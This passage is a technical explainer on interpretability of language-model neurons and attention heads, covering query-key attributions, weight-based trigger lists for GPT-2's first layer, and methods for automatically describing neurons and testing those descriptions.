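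A group of attention heads, which the researchers call concordance heads, carried the information from "banana" in the "yellow" prompt. Another group, the discordance heads, carried it in the "red" prompt. In the concordance heads, the attention score between the query and the "banana" key rose when the query contained "yellow" and fell when it contained "red". In the discordance heads, "red" raised the score and "yellow" lowered it.

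To test this, Kamath and colleagues changed only the queries of these heads on the "yellow" prompt, weakening one "yellow" feature and adding one "red" feature. The concordance heads then read less from "banana", the discordance heads read more from it, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also change the answer, though changing "No" to "Yes" took a stronger intervention than the reverse.

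The same heads seem to check arithmetic. When Haiku judged whether 18 + 5 = 23, the concordance heads read more strongly from the "5" than from a "6" in its place. The queries at "23" included features for numbers that are five apart, which matched "5" and not "6".

Suppose a neuron that detects plausible properties fires at "yellow" because concordance heads have copied information from "banana". Those heads copy less from "banana" in the "red" prompt, so "yellow" is a trigger token as well as the firing token, and its influence comes through the query. If we froze attention, we would attribute the copied information to "banana" alone.

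Kamath and colleagues found a similar division of roles for antonyms. Given the French for "the opposite of 'small' is", Haiku predicts the French word for "big". When they weakened the features for "opposite" in the queries, Haiku began to predict synonyms of "small". For a head that turns "large" into "small", *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) also found a feature for opposition or contrast among those that shape the query.

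### Knowing when a line is about to end

Much text in books, emails and source code has a fixed line width. To predict a line break, a model has to compare the length of the current line with that width, but it isn't given the length of each token. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted most of the breaks correctly.

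In one prompt, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has reached 42 at the word "called". The next word should be "aluminum", which doesn't fit, so Haiku predicts a line break with probability 0.79.

At the token "called", the residual stream contains an estimate of the number of characters so far in the line, which heads in the first two layers compute from the number and length of the tokens. At the last newline token, it contains the width of the previous line. Some later heads, called boundary heads, compare the two numbers, computing the query from the count and the key from the width. The attention score is highest when the count is slightly below the width, so these heads attend to the newline as the end of the line approaches.

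The researchers found this comparison in the heads' weights. They measured how closely the direction for each possible count aligned with the direction for each possible width. In the residual stream, the alignment was weak, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the boundary head's query and key matrices transformed the directions, the similarity was close to 1 for a count paired with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

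The model needs several boundary heads with different offsets to get a usable estimate of the space left on the line, because one head's output can be nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Features in later layers use this estimate and become active near the end of a line, whatever the current word is.

With attention frozen, the newline would get credit for what the boundary heads supply. But the newline's key and copied value are the same for every later word in that line. Only the attention weight changes, because the count in the query grows with the length of each word since the newline. The words in the line therefore affect the later features through the attention weight but receive no credit for this effect.

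An experiment supports this explanation. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the residual stream that represents the count with the average for a different count, and this changed whether Haiku predicted a line break.

Inserting "@@" into the text while keeping the line length the same also disturbed the counting. In records of code changes, this sequence marks a place where a line count might sensibly restart. Attention heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attended to "@@", and Haiku no longer predicted the line break reliably. Of 180 two-character sequences, most left the line break as the top prediction. Sequences that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower its probability more. This is only a correlation, and code symbols could also affect the prediction in other ways.

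An attribution graph first connected the previous newline to the predicted line break. Query-key attributions then showed that the strongest pair was a key feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters and a query feature for a current count of 35 to 50.

It isn't clear how widely models use this kind of comparison. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for it in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B, using bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers. They found similar representations when the model could read the quantity from nearby tokens. When it had to combine information across positions, the representations were more complicated or had no clear structure.

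### Reading from a word for what it carries

A head can also select an earlier word because of information that another head placed there. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a text about a trip to Zambia. At "Ivory", the start of "Ivory Coast", a head gave an attention weight of 0.87 to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

The strongest pair in the query-key attributions was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had read from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambian features at the position of "a". The "a" was a relay position, but here the information it held also affected where the later head read.

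The head seems to attend more to places that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that list five cities and say they are all in one country, although one isn't. In 98% of the sentences, the head gave the foreign city more attention than any other city. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" in the original text, the attention on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries as replacements, the median attention was 0.27.

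The replacement shows that the country in the query matters. The evidence for "chikumbuso" comes from tracing what the earlier head wrote, and replacing that word would be a more direct test.

Explaining single examples may also fail to reveal a general rule. Luger and colleagues studied a head that helps measure line width and found that it also connects the parts of split words and the two tokens of a year such as 1776. Query-key attributions for the years showed a match between "1" and the three digits that follow, but they did not show that the head responds strongly only to years from 1000 to 1986. The researchers found that range by trying one year after another.

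### Competition between positions

Query-key attributions explain attention scores, but a neuron's input depends on attention weights, and each weight depends on the scores of all positions. In the first example, the attention score of "London" rose by ln 9. If that score had stayed the same and the score of the beginning-of-text token had fallen by ln 9, the weights would still have become 0.9 and 0.1. Expanding only the score of "London" would then show no change.

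For two positions, we can expand the difference between their scores instead, because it determines the ratio of their weights:

a(t, s₁) / a(t, s₂) = e^(score(t, s₁) − score(t, s₂))

In a long text, any of several hundred positions could be the relevant rival. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the pairs for all of them, including those that lower a score, but cannot automatically find the important ones. Luger and colleagues give the example of a head that reads from one type of word if it is present and from another type otherwise. Studying one pair of positions at a time wouldn't reveal this rule.

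### From learned features to neurons

Most of these experiments explain connections between learned features, and they measure attention weights or the model's predictions. The algebra applies to neurons without change, because they too add their vectors to the residual stream. With the normalisation scale held fixed, an attention score includes a term for every pair of neurons:

contribution of neurons i and j = a_i × a_j × (w_out,i)ᵀ M w_out,j

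Here neuron i is at the current position and neuron j is at the earlier one. Unlike learned features, neurons leave no reconstruction error. But halfway through Llama 3.1 8B, about 229,000 neurons have contributed to each position, so a single attention score involves more than 50 billion pairs. The sum also includes the outputs of attention heads, which one has to trace back further.

Several methods avoid listing these pairs by looking for a few directions that explain most of a head's choices. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional signals that one part of a model writes and an attention head reads. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* improves on this method and needs only one run of the model and no separately trained features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing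 Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts.

Several heads can share one job, so a single head may be the wrong unit to study. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore divided the weights of a small language model into simple pieces, many of which span several heads. They write attention scores as sums over pairs of these pieces. One pair detects "it" followed by a linking verb. The model has only four layers and 67 million parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on larger models.

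We can test the two routes separately for a particular neuron by patching. Suppose we replace "London" with "Texas" in the text that ends in "near", and the weight falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the score of the copied value falls from 4 to −3.

| What we take from the "Texas" text | Head's contribution | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | – |
| Copied value only | 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7 | −6.3 |
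| Attention weights only | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | −1.6 |
| Both | 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5 | −5.1 |

With attention frozen, the predicted change is −6.3, while the actual change is −5.1. The separate effects don't add up to the actual change because the contribution is the product of the attention weight and the value. Patching only the query at "near" would test the current word's role in the same way.

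## Can the weights alone show which earlier tokens drive a neuron?

The methods described so far need texts in which the neuron fires. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, such texts are almost unnecessary, because the weights fix most of what determines an earlier word's effect on a neuron. Gibson used this to list the words that raise or lower a neuron's input, with only one ordinary text as data.

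### A score for every token in the vocabulary

Because a first-layer head reads only a word's own embedding and position, the score of "London" for a given neuron is nearly the same in every text. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary and 12 first-layer heads, so the full table for one neuron has about 600,000 scores. A computer can calculate and sort all of them without running the model, even those for words too rare to appear in a sample of text.

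Elhage and colleagues built tables like this for a head's effect on the next token. They noted that the query-key part gives an attention score for any pair of tokens, but that scores for different current tokens aren't comparable and there is no clearly correct way to normalise them. An attention weight depends on the scores of all the tokens in a text, so it can't be calculated from the model's weights alone.

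Attention scores still help identify words that belong together. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) splits each first-layer attention score in GPT-2 into six terms, which separate the effects of tokens from those of positions. When the current token is "tarian", head 4's token-to-token term is higher for "Liber" than for any other token in the vocabulary, and the two form "Libertarian". Head 7's token-to-token term scored 0.88 on average at separating pairs that form a word or phrase from other pairs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This term identifies likely partners for the current token, but a word's effect on a neuron also depends on its attention weight.

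### Separating position from content

Gibson writes the attention weight on position i as a product of two factors, divided by a total:

weight on position i = pos(i) × content(i) / D

D = sum over positions j up to the current one of pos(j) × content(j)

The first factor, pos(i), is the positional kernel, the weight the head would give position i if every token in the text were identical, so its values sum to one. The content factor depends on which token is at position i, and D is the softmax denominator. For example, if the kernel is 0.016 at the position of "colour", the content factor for "colour" is 1.5, and D is 1.2, then "colour" gets an attention weight of 0.016 × 1.5 / 1.2 = 0.02.

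This split isn't exact in GPT-2. The model adds the token and position vectors and then divides by the length of the sum, which mixes the two. But the vectors are almost at right angles, and the length of the position vector changes slowly along the text, so Gibson could approximate the division. To measure the error, Gibson compared approximate and true attention weights on 100 web texts:

total variation distance = ½ × sum over positions of |approximate weight − true weight|

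The distance was typically about 0.05, so the approximation puts about 5% of the attention on the wrong positions. The effect on a neuron is at most this distance times the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the text. With scores between −3 and 4, as in the "London" and "Texas" example, one head's contribution could be off by up to 0.35. The error should usually be much smaller for a neuron that adds up small contributions from many words.

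The kernels differ between heads. In an earlier post by Gibson, *contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2*, heads 3, 4 and 7 read mainly the previous five tokens, and heads 1 and 5 read copies of the current token. The kernels of heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 decay over roughly 50 tokens. These six heads supply the British-English neuron.

### Why the denominator hardly changes

The remaining obstacle is D, which depends on every token in the text. Gibson's solution is to treat it as a constant, because D is a weighted average of content factors, and an average over many tokens varies little. If the tokens were independent draws from the same distribution, Chebyshev's inequality would give a limit:

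chance that D differs from its mean by t or more ≤ (sum of pos(i)²) × (variance of the content factor) / t²

If a head spreads its kernel evenly over m tokens, the sum of squares is 1/m. Suppose the content factor has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25. With 50 tokens, the chance that D is off by 0.2 or more is at most 12.5%. With five tokens, the formula gives 125%, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 100%. The argument therefore works for heads that spread over many tokens and depend little on content, but not for heads that join word pieces.

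Words in real text aren't independent, so Gibson also measured the denominators, always with "the" as the current token. Within a text, they were moderately stable from one position to the next. Across 1,000 web texts, they clustered around a common value, more tightly for some heads than for others.

This second result doesn't follow from the inequality, which allows each kind of text to have a different mean. Heads 0, 6 and 8 varied most, because their content factors depend on whether a token is a stop word (a very common word such as "the" or "of"), and some texts contain more stop words than others. Program code produced outliers in heads 6 and 8, and a Java file was also an outlier in head 2.

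The values of D can't be read from the weights, so a second post by Gibson, *positional kernels of attention heads*, concludes that the method can't be based on weights alone. It also needs a calibration text, and Gibson chose one with an average share of stop words. The model processes this text once, and the method uses the denominators measured there in place of those of every other text.

If a head's denominator is wrong, every word's contribution through that head is wrong by the same factor. For example, if D is 0.9 in the calibration text and 1.2 in another text, the method overestimates all of the head's contributions in the second text by a third. Each head's ranking of words stays the same, and the combined ranking changes only because the balance between the six heads shifts. The list of triggers should therefore be more reliable than the predicted size of the neuron's input.

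### One list for six heads

Because the six kernels are so similar, Gibson replaced them with a single median kernel. Each vocabulary token v then has one number for each neuron:

contribution(v) = sum over the six heads of content(v) × score(v) / D

input from the six heads ≈ sum over positions i of pos(i) × contribution(token at i)

The content factor, the score and D differ between heads. The second line is a running average of the preceding words, each weighted by its contribution. Word order affects this average only through distance.

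Suppose "colour" has a contribution of 8 and the kernel at a distance of d tokens is 0.02 × e^(−d/50). A "colour" ten tokens back adds about 0.13 to the neuron's input, and one 100 tokens back adds about 0.02, so a single word rarely decides whether such a neuron fires.

To find neurons that depend on context, Gibson ranked the absolute contributions of all tokens for each of the 3,072 first-layer neurons and kept a neuron if the 20th largest exceeded 5.0. Gibson chose this threshold to keep at least 100 neurons. An earlier rule used only the largest contribution, so one odd token could have been enough to select a neuron.

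The language model DeepSeek-R1 then labelled each neuron based on its 50 highest-ranked tokens. Neuron 508 has "Jupiter", "telescope" and "galaxies" near the top of its list, and DeepSeek-R1 labelled it "Astronomy and Space Science". Other labels include cryptocurrency, American football and legal language. All of the paper's experiments took less than ten minutes in total on one graphics card.

The published list makes these neurons look somewhat tidier than they are. Gibson told DeepSeek-R1 to be strict in rejecting neurons and left out several that encode offensive stereotypes. Some of the remaining labels fit poorly. Neuron 1292 is labelled "Health and Nutrition", but its top tokens include "income", "rivers" and "apartments" as well as "protein" and "cholesterol". As with labels based on text excerpts, someone still has to work out what the words have in common.

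### British against American English

The British-English neuron is number 704. Gibson describes it as separating Commonwealth from American English, since Australian words also raise its input. These are some of the 50 tokens at each end of its list, grouped by type:

| | Raise the input | Lower the input |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "favour", "centre", "programme" | "favor", "center", "program" |
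| Places | "Manchester", "Sydney", "Dublin" | "Seattle", "Oregon", "Iowa" |
| Politics and institutions | "Labour", "MPs", "NHS" | "GOP" |
| Word choice | "whilst", "keen" | "mom", "gotten", "folks" |
| Word pieces | "recogn", "organis", "isation" | "izes", "izations" |

"Recogn" looks neutral but ranks third in the list, probably because "recognize" is a single token, which appears at the American end, while "recognise" splits into pieces. "Recogn" on its own is then a sign of British spelling. Someone who saw only a few excerpts could easily miss this.

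American words matter as much to the neuron as British ones. *positional kernels of attention heads* compares the neuron to a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that sorts texts by adding up the evidence from each word separately. "Favor" counts against British English just as "favour" counts for it. DeepSeek-R1 labelled the neuron "UK Culture and Governance", which leaves out the American words.

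The neuron didn't fire on the calibration text, so it can't have been selected because of something in that text. Gibson argues that this makes the method less prone to the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, where a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset.

However, a list ranked by contribution doesn't account for how often each token occurs. A token that contributes 8 but appears once in 10,000 tokens adds less on average than one that contributes 1 and appears once in 100. *contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2* gives a possible example in neuron 1621, whose top tokens include the years 1917 and 1943 and the name "Sherman". The neuron might combine "war" with "not the 21st century", in which case the extremes of the list might be misleading about how ordinary words affect it.

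The list also doesn't show what the neuron does once it fires. Neuron 300 responds to British text too, but it writes to the residual stream in the opposite direction from neuron 704. The post suggests that the two may partly cancel, which would keep their combined output from getting too large.

### Comparison with the model's real values

To test the approximation, Gibson ran the model on 1,000 random web texts and calculated what the six heads actually contributed to each neuron's input. The median correlation between predicted and true contributions was 0.9485. The median fraction of variance unexplained was 0.1426, where

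fraction of variance unexplained = average of (true − predicted)² / variance of the true values

If the predictions were right on average and correctly scaled, a correlation of 0.9485 would leave only about 10% of the variance unexplained. The rest of the error is probably a consistent bias, although medians over many neurons can't be compared exactly. Gibson reports a small bias for some neurons and has no explanation for it.

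The cause is clearer for neuron 1710, which responds to religious texts. The method consistently underestimates the neuron's input from the Bible, which has an unusual share of stop words.

This is good evidence that the approximation captures what the six heads supply, but it doesn't test whether the neuron fires, which also depends on the current token, the other six heads and the bias. *contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2* compared neuron 1710's full pre-activation with an estimate that included these terms. The estimate followed the general course of the true values and was mostly on the same side of the neuron's threshold, but it was off by about 0.5 at individual positions.

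The results also hold only under particular conditions, because Gibson fixed the current token as "the" and calculated the lists for the middle of GPT-2's 1,024-token window. According to the same post, most other current tokens also have stable denominators, but fixing the token is probably the largest source of error. Near the start of a text, the beginning-of-text token takes much of the attention, which weakens the influence of all other words. For program code, Gibson suggests calibrating on code, or grouping texts with similar denominators and calibrating each group separately.

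### Other ways of encoding position

GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, which few current models do. The analysis would be easier with the methods used in T5 and ALiBi, which add a number that depends on distance directly to the attention score. The positional kernel is then the softmax of these numbers. Kamoda and colleagues found that GPT-2's learned position vectors produce a similar pattern, in which the preference for nearby tokens declines roughly linearly with distance, with a wave added to it.

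Rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys in Llama and Qwen models, is harder to handle because which of two words a head attends to more can change with distance. Gibson gives the example of a head that attends more to one word than another at even positions and does the reverse at odd ones, so no single content factor could describe it. A preliminary look at Pythia models, which also use rotary encoding, didn't rule out such behaviour.

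The difficulty may be smaller for heads that summarise a long stretch of text. Rotary encoding rotates different parts of the query and key at different speeds. The fastest part rotates by one radian per token, and the slowest by roughly 0.0001 radians, or less than 0.01 radians over 50 tokens. A head that relies on the slow parts is almost unaffected by position within that range, so its attention should split into the two factors fairly well.

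The value-output part is simpler in these models because they add no position vector to the embedding, and rotary encoding doesn't change the values a head copies. A first-layer head therefore copies exactly the same thing from "London" at every position. The scores need no approximation, and only the attention weights are uncertain.

### Deeper layers

From the second layer on, earlier words have already changed the vector at "London", so no fixed table can give the value that attention copies from it. A fixed table can't give the attention scores either, because the queries and keys have also changed.

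Some second-layer heads in GPT-2 Small may also have a simple kernel. In sample attention patterns on text from the Bible, *contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2* found many second-layer heads that seem to depend almost entirely on position. Their denominators should be very stable. But these heads average vectors that the first layer has changed, so their input is no longer a plain list of words.

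Denominators could also behave differently in larger models. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that at layer 2 of Mistral-7B, the vectors at the beginning-of-text token and the first newline are hundreds of times as long as a typical token's. Such tokens attract a lot of attention. If one of them supplies most of a denominator, averaging over many words would no longer keep it stable. The denominator could still be stable if the query stayed the same, but in deeper layers the query changes with the text.

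One could instead measure average attention on a large body of text rather than derive it from the weights. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, recorded for every head the average attention from each of the 1,000 most common tokens to each of the others. Starting from the embeddings, they used these averages to predict each token's average vector in every layer. In GPT-2 Small, the cosine similarity between the predicted and true averages was above 0.9 through the middle layers and above 0.75 in the last layer. Predictions for Gemma 2 and Qwen3-14B were also accurate in most layers, but the Llama models were an exception.

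Their comparisons suggest that two of Gibson's simplifications would fail in deeper layers. Reusing the first layer's averages throughout the model made predictions clearly worse. Giving every current token the same attention pattern also made them worse, and differences between tokens mattered more with depth. A list calculated only for "the" would therefore probably be less representative in deeper layers.

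But Adler and colleagues predict a token's average vector over many texts, while a context neuron responds to what differs between texts. In three sizes of Pythia model, replacing every head's attention with its average hardly affected predictions early in training. Around the time induction heads formed, it began to make predictions worse, because the positions a head attended to had become linked to the information at those positions. For heads like these, a list of average effects would leave out how attention varies with the text.

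## Can descriptions of neurons include their earlier triggers?

Beyond the first layer, we can't tell from the weights alone which words drive a neuron, so a description has to start from texts in which the neuron fires. Whether it mentions earlier words then depends largely on what the describing model receives. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, written by an 8-billion-parameter language model they finetuned for the task. On automated metrics, the descriptions are about as good as a human expert's. The describing model receives excerpts with marks on the tokens where the neuron fires. It can mention an earlier word, but the marks don't show which one matters.

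Three projects from 2026 start from other evidence. One marks the words credited with the activation, another traces the other neurons involved, and the third examines what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

### Marking the words that receive credit

In ADAG, Arora and colleagues kept this explainer but changed which tokens are marked. ADAG uses RelP to calculate each token's input attribution and marks the tokens whose attribution exceeds a threshold. In the first worked example, the older display would mark "the", where the neuron fires, while ADAG would mark "London", which gets most of the attribution. The explainer needs no retraining because both displays assign one number to each token.

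The explainer writes several candidate descriptions. A second finetuned model, the simulator, uses each description to predict every token's credit. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual credits, as in the method of Bills and colleagues, which uses activations instead.

ADAG describes effects on the output separately. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes this description from the texts and the contributions to each of the most likely next tokens, rescaled to whole numbers from −10 to 10. It then tries to predict those numbers from the description without seeing them. The description can cover words that never appear in the text, such as "Austin" in a question about Dallas.

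The marks are sparse, since the best threshold that Arora and colleagues compared was the highest one that still marks at least one distinct piece of text. This works well for a neuron with one strong trigger. But if thirty British spellings each add about 0.05, tiny differences determine which ones are marked, and the explainer may receive a text with only "colour" marked. Words with negative credit are never marked, so a description of the British-English neuron would probably leave out "Texas" and "color".

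ADAG's display can also fail to show where the neuron fires, because it marks the firing token only if that token itself receives enough credit. The description "British place names" would fit both a neuron that fires at "London" and one that fires at a "the" fifty words after "London".

### Groups instead of single neurons

ADAG describes groups of neurons that have similar credits and similar effects. For two neurons in the same text, it calculates

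similarity = 2 × I × O / (I + O)

where I is the cosine similarity of their input attributions and O is that of their output contributions, with negative values set to zero. It then averages this number over the texts. If I is 0.9 and O is 0.1, the similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Two neurons that both respond to "Dallas", one raising the score of "Austin" and the other lowering it, have a similarity of zero and usually end up in different groups.

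Arora and colleagues tested this on questions about state capitals, dividing the neurons into 64 groups. Almost no pairs of neurons within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% to 23% of pairs when the groups came from three standard clustering methods.

The explainer receives the group's average credits, so its description may not fit every member. If all the credit goes to "Dallas" for three neurons and to "state" for a fourth, the averages are 0.75 and 0.25, and the description may mention only "Dallas". ADAG's groups overlap. Their silhouette score, which compares how close members are to their own group with how close they are to the nearest other group, was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1.

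### How ADAG's descriptions scored

Arora and colleagues compared ADAG's descriptions with a human expert's on eight groups that researchers had picked by hand for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The expert received the same information as the explaining model, and the simulator scored both sets of descriptions. The scores below are rounded, with the model's best input descriptions first.

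| Group | Input, model | Input, human | Output, model | Output, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| state | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Dallas | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| capital | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Texas | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| say a capital | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| location | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| say a location | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| say Austin | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
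| Mean | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

On average, the model scored about the same as the expert on input attribution (0.774 against 0.779) and much better on output effects (0.812 against 0.648). The model and the expert worked from the same evidence. The table doesn't compare marks on credited tokens with marks on firing tokens, so it can't show that ADAG's descriptions are better than ordinary ones at naming earlier triggers.

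The comparison also favours the model because each of its scores is the best of twenty attempts. If the scores of twenty attempts were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best would on average be about 0.19 above the mean. The simulator may also make better predictions from a model's wording than from a person's, especially for output effects, where Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions.

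The model's best input descriptions were for "state", "Dallas" and "capital", all words in the question. Its worst were for "say Austin" and "say a location", which are named after what they make the model output. Neurons in these two groups probably combine information from several words, so a few marks may not be enough to explain them.

The state-capitals questions are also nearly identical apart from the city. One of the 64 groups has the input description "the word 'capital'". A description like this can predict the credits well on these questions because the same word always appears in the same place. The description may not hold for a text about capital letters or capital punishment.

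A trigger can also be lost in the last step, when Claude Opus 4.6 condenses the input and output descriptions into a label of a few words. One group's input description mentions "Gulf" in "Gulfport", a city in Mississippi, and its output description mentions Louisiana. Its label, "Louisiana geography", omits Gulfport. Labels can also vary between runs. One group is labeled "Oklahoma Tulsa" in one list and "Ohio Oklahoma", without the city, in another.

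Arora and colleagues checked the labels by switching groups off, which tests a group's effect on the model's output but not what triggers the group. With the "Dallas Texas" group off, the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. But with the "Los Angeles California" group off, the model still gave "Sacramento" a probability of 89.1%, so a fitting label doesn't guarantee a large effect.

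### When the credits are wrong

ADAG uses RelP's credits both as evidence for the explainer and as the correct answers for the simulator. If the credits are wrong, a description that repeats the error still gets a high score.

For example, when attention was frozen, "London" got credit for everything that an attention head supplied at "near", even though "near" had itself increased the head's attention to "London". ADAG's explainer might write "British place names", and the simulator could predict the credits perfectly, but the description would still omit the current word's effect on how strongly the neuron fires.

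Query-key attributions could supply this missing information. Arora and colleagues suggest adding them as a further kind of evidence but haven't yet studied them for neurons. ADAG also ignores attribution to the beginning-of-text token, so its descriptions can't show when a neuron fires because earlier words drew attention away from that token.

### Tracing the neurons behind a firing

Tigges and colleagues start from the other neurons in the model and treat what the texts have in common as a secondary question. For a given firing, they trace which upstream neurons drove the activation and which downstream neurons used the output. They call the result a subcircuit. They then cluster a neuron's subcircuits into modes, each a different role the neuron plays.

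In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons have only one mode, or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. An exception is a neuron that usually responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. A description based on its strongest examples could easily miss the second mode.

An upstream neuron at the same position affects the firing neuron through the residual stream, while one at an earlier position can affect it only through attention. Suppose a neuron for British places fires at "London", and an attention head copies its output to the later word "the", where the firing neuron is active. A subcircuit that includes this upstream neuron leads directly to "London". But if the trace reaches only a neuron at "the" that responds to British text, it explains part of the mechanism and doesn't reveal an earlier word, so one has to trace that neuron too. Attention can also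 copy the embedding of "London" directly, without an upstream neuron.

Modes could separate triggers that look the same in an ordinary display. If a neuron fires at "the" after British spellings in some texts and after British place names in others, the display highlights "the" in both cases. The upstream neurons may differ, which would put the cases in different modes. But if both kinds of word activate the same upstream neuron first, the subcircuits may look alike, and modes wouldn't separate the triggers.

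Tigges and colleagues focus on strong activations, those above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Out of 500 tokens, that is about 15 at each end. They found that these activations have most of the influence on the rest of the model. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers to zero, its loss rose by only 2.9%.

This is a good reason to describe strong activations first. But the 2.9% is an average over the whole model, so some neurons' weak activations could still be useful. A context neuron that responds weakly throughout a text might be one example.

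### What the tests of these descriptions can detect

AI agents run experiments on each neuron and then write its description. Tigges and colleagues test these descriptions by detection, simulation, input synthesis and mode classification, the last of which concerns the different roles of a single neuron.

In the detection test, where a judge model reached 95% accuracy, the passages in which the neuron doesn't fire were random text. A description that omits a trigger can still score well against random text. For example, an imaginary neuron might fire at "stop" only after "don't". If the test used 100 passages in which it fires and 100 random ones in which it doesn't, and two of the random ones contained "stop", a judge given the description "the word 'stop'" would get 198 of 200 right, or 99%. If all 100 comparison passages contained "stop" without "don't", the same judge would get only 50%.

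The simulation test replaces a neuron's real activations with ones that a model predicts from the description, token by token. Its score is

recovery = damage repaired by the predicted activations / most damage that could be repaired

If ablating the neuron does 12 units of damage, 10 of them might be repairable. If the predicted activations repair 7.3 of those 10, the recovery is 73%, which is the figure Tigges and colleagues report for strong activations.

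A good result on this test is more informative than a high correlation because it accounts for how much each error affects the rest of the model. The result still depends on which texts the test uses.

In the input-synthesis test, a model writes new text from a neuron's description. This text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A model told only that a neuron responds to "stop" would probably not achieve this if the neuron also needed an earlier "don't". This result is therefore the best evidence of the three that the descriptions contain enough information to activate the neurons, including any earlier words they need.

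A paragraph that makes a neuron fire may contain too many cues to show which ones matter. For the British-English neuron, a writer might use "London", "colour" and "BBC" in the same paragraph, whether the description said "British spelling" or "British culture". The neuron would fire strongly either way. To find out which words mattered, researchers would have to replace them separately and together.

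### Describing what a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron by its contribution to the output. Earlier words can change whether the neuron adds or subtracts its writing vector, and how much of it, but not the vector itself. An output description therefore stays valid when the trigger changes, but for the same reason it can't identify the trigger.

Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read the writing vectors. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here describes how small changes in the residual stream at one layer affect what the model computes later. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions. Applying the average to a neuron's writing vector estimates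 which words the neuron promotes after later layers have processed its output.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, point out that some positions give very noisy slopes, which can spoil the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, clusters the activations at each layer, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. But it still uses one fixed table per layer, so a neuron's reading is the same whatever the earlier text.

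An output description can add that the neuron contributes "John" for both John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, two kinds of text that otherwise have little in common. The activation-based method of Choi and colleagues produced the description that omits "John".

This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it contributes "John" by adding a negative multiple of its writing vector. Anyone who read the writing vector without checking the activation's sign would find words that the neuron makes less likely.

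Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, which suggests that a short output description is usually enough. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single trigger. For example, the "John" neuron contributes one concept but has at least two unrelated kinds of trigger, which an output description would merge.

In another experiment, the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. "Adds 'John'" is therefore a fair description of one neuron's contribution, but the model may still answer "John" without that neuron.

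Researchers can combine a neuron's output description with evidence about when the neuron fires. For safety applications, Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons using both kinds of evidence. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

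These neurons outperform a keyword search, but that doesn't show that earlier text matters. They might do better because they take context into account, or because they respond to words that aren't on the keyword list.

### Scoring a description on matched texts

We can score a description of a neuron more directly by checking whether it predicts how the neuron responds when one word changes. Suppose the neuron fires at any word after a British place name. We can take a text in which it fires at "the" after "London" and compare three descriptions.

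| Change to the text | Neuron's activation | "The word 'the'" | "British place names" | "Any word after a British place name" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "London" to "Texas" | Falls | Predicts no change | Predicts a fall | Predicts a fall |
| "London" to "Leeds" | Stays high | Predicts no change | Predicts no change | Predicts no change |
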